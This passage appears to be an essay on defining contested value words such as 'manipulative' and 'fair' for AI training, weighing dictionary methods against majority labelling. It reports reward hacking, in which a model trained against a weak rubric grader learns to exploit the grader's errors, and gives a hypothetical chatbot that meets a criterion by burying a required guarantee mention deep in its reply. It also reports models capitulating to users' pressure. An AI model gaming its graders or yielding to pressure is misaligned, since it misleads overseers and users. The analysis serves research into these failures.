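If a developer doesn't explicitly choose a sense of a value word, the system will still use one by default. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) make this point about "justice" in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*. They describe six conceptions from Western philosophy and ask how each would change a system like COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. On the view that free exchange makes a distribution just,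 the system would put a price on liberty, much as bail already does, instead of predicting crime. On the view that people should receive what they need, it would start with what detention interrupts, such as earning a living and keeping a home. In the example of the five raters, sense 1 became the default only because three of the five people hired happened to use it.

The person choosing may also have an interest in the result. A company that sells chatbots to shops would benefit from sense 1, which doesn't restrict the sales pitch. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes an audit for definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would suit this case. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that something meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. The audit can't show that a definition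 is wrong, and so far only its inventor has applied it, but it would record the company's interest alongside its choice.

Another option is to borrow an outside standard. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. This would limit the company's freedom to define those terms to suit itself. But the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't define manipulation, so someone would still have to decide what it implies about warranties.

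Whatever the decision, the entry should state it in a way that lets people dispute it. It might read: "From December 2026, the chatbot must avoid both senses. Two of five raters objected that pressure for a patient's own good is not manipulative."

The date matters because revising a definition can make it look as if the world has changed. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, revised its definition of a protest between 2021 and 2024. When Mamaev and colleagues had models label the same texts under both versions, the share counted as protests was 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points lower under the newer one. A developer who revised the definition of "manipulative" and then reported that manipulation had fallen could be mistaking the effect of the revision for a change in behavior. Annotators also change their minds without any revision. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating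 Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) describes how people's idea of a category shifts as they label, so a developer should have them relabel some early items later on.

### Using the entry in conversation

A shop's chatbot that has to decide whether to mention a guarantee should follow the governing sense, and it doesn't need to discuss semantics with the customer. But suppose a user asks whether her mother was being manipulative by saying she would be heartbroken if the user moved abroad. The developer's rule governs only what the chatbot may do, so it doesn't determine what the user means by "manipulative."

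Here the model could name the senses it is using. It could explain that the remark would be manipulative in one sense if the mother was exaggerating to stop her daughter thinking clearly, and in another if she was putting her own comfort ahead of her daughter's interests. It could add that many people wouldn't use the word for a parent who was honestly describing her feelings. If the answer depended on what grown children owe their parents, the model should say that people disagree about that, rather than just answer yes or no.

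*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes three habits that would keep such disagreements visible. "Scoping" means marking the limits of a view, "signalling" means pointing out a conflict with other reasonable views or with evidence, and "repair" means changing position for a reason rather than because the user is annoyed. A stock disclaimer doesn't count as scoping, and "it depends" doesn't count as signalling. The chatbot has no new reason to change its answer if the daughter just insists that it call her mother manipulative, but it does have one if she adds that her mother faked an illness the last time the daughter planned to move.

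They tested this with 198 short scripted conversations in which a user made a claim about a contested matter and then pressed it without adding evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of them. Coders judged 18.4% of its revisions principled and 49.1% capitulation, with the rest in between. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user in 81.4%. Both models are now old. Coders also had instructions to record capitulation when the basis for a revision was unclear, so the capitulation rate may be too high.

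The study's summary score is less reliable than these percentages. For conversations with one moment of pressure, it is

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,G_i\,R_i$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations. For the reply under pressure in conversation $i$, $S_i$ is 1 if it contains scoping, $G_i$ is 1 if it contains signalling, and both are otherwise 0. $R_i$ runs from 0 for capitulation to 1 for a principled revision or a justified refusal to budge. A reply without scoping therefore scores zero. Only 11.6% of Claude's replies under pressure contained scoping, so the average over all the conversations can't exceed 0.116, but the paper reports 0.21. That figure must come from a different calculation or a smaller set of conversations.

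"Principled" is also a value word, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone may share their coders' idea of a good reason. Someone who accepts religious tradition or personal experience as a source of reasons might see something as principled even though a coder saw it as surrender. One of the paper's suggestions is to report a separate score for each stated standard, which in effect records the word's sense along with the label.

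### An experiment

No published study appears to have tested a full procedure of this kind against majority labelling for a value word. *Revolt* comes closest. Chang and colleagues compared it with ordinary crowd labelling, but they wanted to do without detailed written guidelines rather than improve them.

A fair test would randomly assign annotators to three groups. The first would label chatbot replies as manipulative or not, using only a short rule. The second would do the same using detailed guidelines as long as the full entry but based on a single definition. The third would use the full entry and judge each reply against both of its senses. The second group is essential because Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines alone greatly increase agreement.

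All three groups should make the same number of judgements. With 10,000 each, the first two could label 2,000 replies five times each, while the third could label only 1,000. The experimenters would then train copies of one model on each set of labels and have them talk to customers and patients in new situations.

Scoring the models is the hardest part. Scoring them against majority labels would favour the first two groups, and scoring them against the entry's own senses would favour the third. The experimenters could score them more neutrally by telling the customers everything afterwards, including that the guarantee already covered most repairs, and asking whether they felt manipulated and why. If 30% of customers said yes about one model and 20% about another, the experimenters would need roughly 290 customers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also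 need to train each model several times, because two training runs on the same labels can produce different behaviour.

The design could borrow two precautions from Mamaev and colleagues. They ran a pilot on 300 texts and registered their analysis before the main experiment, and they reworded definitions to see how much wording alone mattered. If rewording an entry changed the trained model's behaviour as much as replacing it with the single-definition guidelines, the experiment would provide no evidence about senses. If the second and third groups produced equally good models, a developer could write one detailed definition and make half as many judgements on each reply.

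## Where the comparison with dictionaries fails

Even if an experiment favoured the full entry, it would show only which chatbot people found manipulative, not how a chatbot should behave. Describing how people speak differs in several ways from deciding how a machine should behave, and some of these differences seriously weaken the comparison. Majority labelling has several of the same faults, so a weakness in the dictionary approach isn't always a reason to prefer a vote.

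### Usage and conduct

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore asked how to define "good" and set aside the lexicographer's answer, writing that his business was "not with its proper usage, as established by custom". He accepted that anyone could discover the custom, but knowing what English speakers mean by "good" still leaves the question of which things are good. Moore mocked people who answered that question by citing usage. They tell others to act in a certain way, he wrote, "because most people use a certain word to denote conduct such as this".

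He made the same complaint about opinions. He thought that people who want to know what is good aren't asking which actions others approve of, though they may be glad to know. This objection applies to majority labelling as much as to dictionaries. If 80% of annotators approve of a chatbot's reply, the developer has learned what the annotators approve of, but not whether the reply is good.

Moore supported his view with what philosophers now call the open question argument. Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant". Asking whether a pleasant thing is good would then be like asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. But people can sensibly argue about the first question, so the two words can't mean the same thing. Moore thought every proposed definition would have this problem, including complicated ones such as "what we desire to desire". He concluded that goodness is a simple property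 that nobody can define, much as nobody can define yellow for a person who has never seen it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reports that philosophers are far from agreeing on this argument. William Frankena objected in 1939 that it begs the question, because someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks that "pleasure is good" *is* true by definition, however informative it sounds. A related objection is that people can use a concept without fully knowing what it contains, so a correct definition may surprise them. Moore's defenders answer that a correct definition normally comes to look obvious after enough thought, whereas "pleasure is good" still looks open to argument.

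Another objection, influential since the 1970s, compares goodness with water. "Water" and "H2O" have different meanings, but chemists discovered by experiment that they refer to the same stuff. "Good" and "pleasant" might likewise refer to the same property. Some philosophers reply that "good" doesn't seem to work like "water". They imagine another planet whose lakes are filled with a different liquid, which its people call "water". Those people wouldn't contradict us by saying that water isn't H2O. But if they called cruelty good, they would seem to contradict us, whatever had led them to use the word that way.

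A developer can leave this argument unsettled, because even if the comparison with water refuted Moore, lexicographers' methods wouldn't be enough to find out what goodness is. Nobody could have discovered that water is H2O by reading citations for "water". If goodness turns out to be a natural property, identifying it will also take a different kind of investigation from a lexicographer's.

Moore's question also stays open for narrower value words. Suppose a chatbot plays on a suicidal user's love for his dog to keep him talking until help arrives. This may well be manipulative in the sense that it bypasses his reasoning, but a developer who agrees can still ask whether the chatbot should do it. Moore worried that people who thought they had a definition would refuse to consider such questions and tell their opponents that the meaning of the word had decided the matter.

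In *Disputing Definitions*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how little a dictionary can decide. Dictionary editors, he writes, are "historians of usage, not legislators of language". He gives the example of two characters, Albert and Barry, who argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. They look up "sound" in Merriam-Webster, which lists one sense about pressure waves, supporting Albert, and another about the sensation of hearing, supporting Barry, so the dictionary doesn't settle their argument.

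His remedy is to stop using the word and talk about "acoustic vibrations" and "auditory experiences" instead. A developer can similarly ask raters about each sense of "fair" separately. He says this ends a substantial fraction of such disputes, but not all of them. It settles the dispute about the tree because Albert and Barry agree about everything that happens in the forest and have no further decision to make. Separating the senses of "fair" doesn't settle which of two families should get a place they both want in an after-school club.

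Because of this difference, a developer can't copy a dictionary's definition into a specification and treat the moral question as settled. The difference is a much weaker objection to using editors' methods, since a developer who has chosen a rule still has to word it so that others understand it as intended. Moore took this for granted when he said it would be foolish to use "good" for something it didn't usually denote, such as a table.

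### Several senses and one action

A reader can look up two senses of "sound" in a dictionary without choosing between them, but a chatbot often has to choose. If a head teacher asks how to fill the last club place, the chatbot can describe both kinds of fairness, but the school will eventually give the place to one child. An agent that assigned places itself would have to act on one view of fairness.

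Rules that forbid something are easier, because there is often an action they allow whichever sense of the contested word is used. The chatbot could tell the woman who has given up her blood pressure tablets what the risks are without mentioning her funeral, and it could tell the customer about the manufacturer's guarantee. The developer might lose some persuasive power and warranty sales, but wouldn't have to decide what "manipulative" means. With "fair" there may be no action that fits every sense, since the school can't both draw lots for a place and reserve it for the neediest family.

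Taking turns is another possibility. Bachmann and colleagues suggest judging an AI system over a series of decisions, so that a group making up 40% of the people affected should be able to influence at least 40% of the outcomes. A school could allocate its club places by lot one year and by need the next. Taking turns would be a strange way to handle manipulation, though, because a chatbot that avoided guilt-tripping on three days out of five and selective sales talk on the other two would be allowed to manipulate people in one sense or the other every day.

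Majority labelling doesn't have this problem, because an odd number of yes-or-no votes always produces an answer. This is an advantage over a dictionary entry that only lists senses, but a much smaller one over an entry that also names a governing sense, as a developer's entry should. It therefore weakens the comparison only slightly for most prohibitions. For rules about dividing something scarce, the entry can describe the choice, but someone still has to make it.

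### Readers who know the language

Editors can leave a lot out of a definition because their readers already speak the language. Merriam-Webster's definition of "side-eye" doesn't explain what a glance is, and readers will usually work out whether the word fits an unusual example. Older computer programs had no comparable knowledge, so the comparison with dictionaries would have failed for them for this reason alone.

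Today's leading language models are probably not much worse than a second human expert at judging whether a text meets a written criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three leading models from different companies to judge whether answers to medical and science questions met written criteria. Measured against human experts' judgements of the same kind, the models' macro-F1 scores were between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, which is about how well human graders agree with one another on similar tasks.

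Smaller models can be far less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues considered one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a grader. In 37.1% of its judgements on medical answers, it accepted a criterion that at least two of the three leading models rejected, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.

A grader that infers what an answer meant, as a helpful friend would, can give credit for claims the answer never made. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a grading model had judged a criterion met and all three leading models had judged it unmet. In 17.9% of them, the answer had never made the required claim and the grader had inferred it from the context. The most common error, at 32.9%, was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. A stronger grader made far fewer errors than a weaker one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

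Anthropic deliberately relies on its models to fill gaps. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations, although this makes the result less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks clear rules make the most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

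A dictionary's readers get their values elsewhere, so a bad definition of "cruel" doesn't make them cruel, and the editor needs no safeguard against that. An AI specification, however, is partly meant to form the judgement that the AI will use to interpret it. Anthropic accepts that this may fail and that Claude may turn out less trustworthy than its constitution describes. It therefore asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and wants that priority to hold even if Claude rejects the company's reasoning.

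In ordinary cases, leading models therefore now understand English about as well as a dictionary's readers do. The remaining difference is that a model may understand a rule without acting on it in the intended spirit. Labels have the same limitation, since a model can learn to predict which replies annotators would reject without tending to avoid them.

### Training against the wording

Developers can also make matters worse by training a model to score well on a written standard. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school judged only by its exam results, for example, may start teaching little except exam technique. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking when a model raises its score on an imperfect substitute for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

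Mahmoud and colleagues documented a clear case. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a good answer. Each question had its own rubric, and a second model graded every answer against it. If $g_k$ is 1 when the grader thinks the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

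$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Training made the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with those of the three leading models, which were not used in the training.

With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the trained model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to accept. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

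The rubrics also had a problem, which the stronger grader didn't solve. The three leading models compared the trained model's medical answers with those it gave before training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions, but without it, they preferred its earlier answers on 78.4%. So on at least 64% of the questions, their preference depended on whether they used the rubric.

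On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer mentions is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

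This evidence is limited because other models made all the comparisons of whole answers, and they may penalize length more than patients would. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once, and they didn't vary the balance of the rubrics to test whether it caused the reversal. But the reversal is so large that these limitations are unlikely to fully explain it.

The draft entry for "manipulative" could be exploited in the same way. Suppose a developer turned its second sense into the criterion "mentions any existing guarantee". A chatbot trained both to meet that criterion and to sell warranties could mention the guarantee in its ninth paragraph, after eight on the cost of repairs. A grader would mark the criterion as met, even though few customers would read that far.

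People exploit dictionary entries, as when some quoted the old definition of "racism" to Kennedy Mitchum. But they wanted support in an argument and weren't testing thousands of sentences to find which ones technically satisfied the entry. Editors also have years to notice a problem, whereas the model trained with the weak grader scored highest on a separate medical test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

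Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins, much as an editor revises a dictionary entry. Both approaches are sensible, but someone has to recognise a fault before repairing it. *Rubric Dropout* detects exploitation by comparing the training grader's scores with a stronger model's, and warns that the stronger model's scores aren't ground truth either. When scoring for "manipulative", the stronger model would apply its own interpretation of the word.

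A developer who switched to human votes would still have this problem. *RubricArmor* cites research by Gao and colleagues, who trained models against a reward model of the kind that learns from people's preferences. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the score from a separate reward model that stood in for the real goal. A reward model trained on majority labels is of the same kind, so it has the same fault.

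In practice, the comparison is weakest when a developer uses a definition as a training target. A definition that has served readers well for fifty years has never had a model optimised against it, so its record is no evidence that it would hold up. The problem is smaller if the developer uses the entry to instruct annotators or gives it to the model to read, and keeps some human judgements out of training to check the result.

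### Authority over other people

Steve Wilhite, who is credited with creating the GIF image format, said that "GIF" begins with a "j" sound. Merriam-Webster lists both that pronunciation and the one with a hard "g". Brewster says that coining a word gives nobody "any special privileges" over how a dictionary treats it, and that a dictionary has to reflect broad usage "to have any legitimacy". Editors therefore claim authority only to report how people use words, and a reader who dislikes the report can ignore it.

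A developer claims much more authority than a lexicographer does. For instance, Anthropic's official processes "get the final say" when people with authority over Claude disagree about safety. The company gives the serious reason that nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good enough for people to trust it without human control. It also admits that an AI which always obeyed its developer would be only as good as the developer's intentions. But whoever decides what "harm" or "manipulative" means for a widely used model affects users who had no say in the decision, as well as people who never use the model.

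Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers an answer. If no single person has the authority to choose, the people affected could choose together by a rule whose properties everyone can inspect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that developers already use such a rule without saying so. Under ideal conditions, the usual reward model ranks responses as the Borda count does, a voting method named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A response's score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative:

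$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$, and the average is over the alternatives $y'$ that the developer happened to include. The ideal conditions are unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

This method has a flaw that matters for chatbots. Suppose the woman who has stopped taking her tablets could get one of two replies. Reply A explains the risks plainly, and reply B plays on her guilt. If 60% of annotators prefer A, A wins. Now add reply C, which makes the same appeal to guilt as B in slightly clumsier words. The 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

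| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A: plain facts | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B: guilt | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Reply C: guilt, clumsier | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues call near-copies such as C "clones", and expect them to be common because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

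Majority labelling would do better here. Many developers first reduce each pair of responses to a majority winner, which according to Halpern and colleagues turns the method into another voting rule, Copeland's. That rule counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins, and A wins both of its contests. But like any majority label, it ignores the margin of each win. The choice of voting rule can therefore decide whether a chatbot learns to use guilt, so it needs a justification too.

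Deciding who votes is even harder. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the affected people are and how much weight each group should have. Equal weight may not be fair, because a patient may have more at stake in a medical chatbot's behaviour than a passer-by does. Equal treatment is also not enough, since a developer who ignored everybody would be treating them equally. They suggest that people should decide these questions democratically too, perhaps through a council that takes expert advice, but someone would then have to decide who chooses the council.

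Voting on written principles instead of individual responses has the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the questions of whose principles any such constitution contains and how it resolves conflicts and ties. Bachmann and colleagues would treat the choice of principles as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. They note that an earlier attempt to write a constitution from public input offered no formal guarantees about how it represented people.

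Voting methods can also rely on the words in dispute. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise people's total welfare subject to conditions such as a limit on the harm to any individual or group, and applies them to real preferences, including some about kidney allocation. Such a limit could protect a minority, but somebody must first decide how to measure harm. The method therefore can't settle a dispute like the one between the hospital and the family of the patient with the missed tumour.

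Ballots also need clear wording. Nearly everyone would vote for a chatbot to be "fair", and the result would hide the disagreement between people who want fair procedures and people who want fair shares. An editor could at least ensure that people were voting on the same question by separating these senses first.

That is a useful contribution, but it doesn't give the developer any authority. The comparison with dictionaries fails completely on legitimacy, because editors earn trust by declining to make the decision that a developer has to make. Majority labelling has the same problem, but it is less obvious because the result looks like a vote of the people affected, even though the labellers are whoever the developer hired.

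### Moral vocabulary in other languages

An editor at Merriam-Webster has to describe only English, while a developer's model may answer users in dozens of languages. Moore could translate "good" as "gut" or "bon" without much loss, but more specific value words are harder to match. German speakers have borrowed the English word "fair" and use it alongside "gerecht", which is closer to "just". The French word "juste" can mean "fair", but also "accurate". A rule requiring a model to be fair may therefore shift in emphasis when translated.

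Language models' moral judgements vary with the language of the conversation. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open models in six languages whether actions were permissible. Some of the questions were translated from English or Chinese datasets. For others, people had judged the dilemmas separately in each language, and the majority verdict counted as the right answer. The models' scores on these questions differed widely.

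| Language | Score against that language's majority labels |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation errors can't explain this pattern, because the dilemmas and labels already existed in each language. The models may have absorbed English speakers' moral views, or may understand Hindi less well. The labels could also contribute, because different people judged the dilemmas in each language. If the Hindi speakers were more evenly divided, their majority's verdicts would have been harder to predict. The results on the Chinese dataset don't clearly show whose values the models had learned. The models scored highest on it in Russian, at only 0.51, and almost as high in English, Chinese and Spanish.

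Farid and colleagues also examined one model's reasons for its verdicts. It reasoned mostly about consequences in five of the languages and mostly about duty in Hindi. The values in its explanations rarely matched those that surveys have found among speakers of the language. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts without bringing its moral reasoning closer to that of the language's speakers.

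One of their measurements illustrates the problem with moral vocabulary. To find out how much the explanations drew on values such as care, loyalty and authority, they took a list of English words associated with each value and translated it into the other five languages. The Hindi explanations scored consistently lower than the English ones. The model may have said less about values in Hindi, or the translated list may miss many of the words Hindi speakers use to talk about them, which a lexicographer would have collected from Hindi texts.

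The cause of the changing verdicts is also uncertain. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) warns that most tests of this kind don't separate the language of the question from the language in which the model reasons. Farid and colleagues changed both at once. If the reasoning language is responsible, a developer might get more consistent verdicts by having the model always reason in the same language, though that language would probably be English.

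Bilingual dictionaries offer a partial solution, since they often give several translations of a word and explain when each one fits. A developer could go further and have native speakers write a separate entry for each language, using evidence from that language. Many languages would have less evidence than English, and it would be more likely to come from a few websites, but the procedure would be the same. This difference is therefore a reason not to translate a single English entry, but a much weaker objection to the editors' methods. Majority labelling has the same problem when the annotators all work in English, and collecting labels in each language would likewise address it.

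The developer still has to make a choice under either remedy. Suppose the Hindi entry for the word nearest to "manipulative" excluded a parent's appeals to guilt. A bilingual user who described her mother's behaviour in Hindi and then in English could properly get two different descriptions. If she asked the chatbot to write to her brother and make him feel guilty enough to visit, the developer would have to decide whether the chatbot's help should depend on which language she used.
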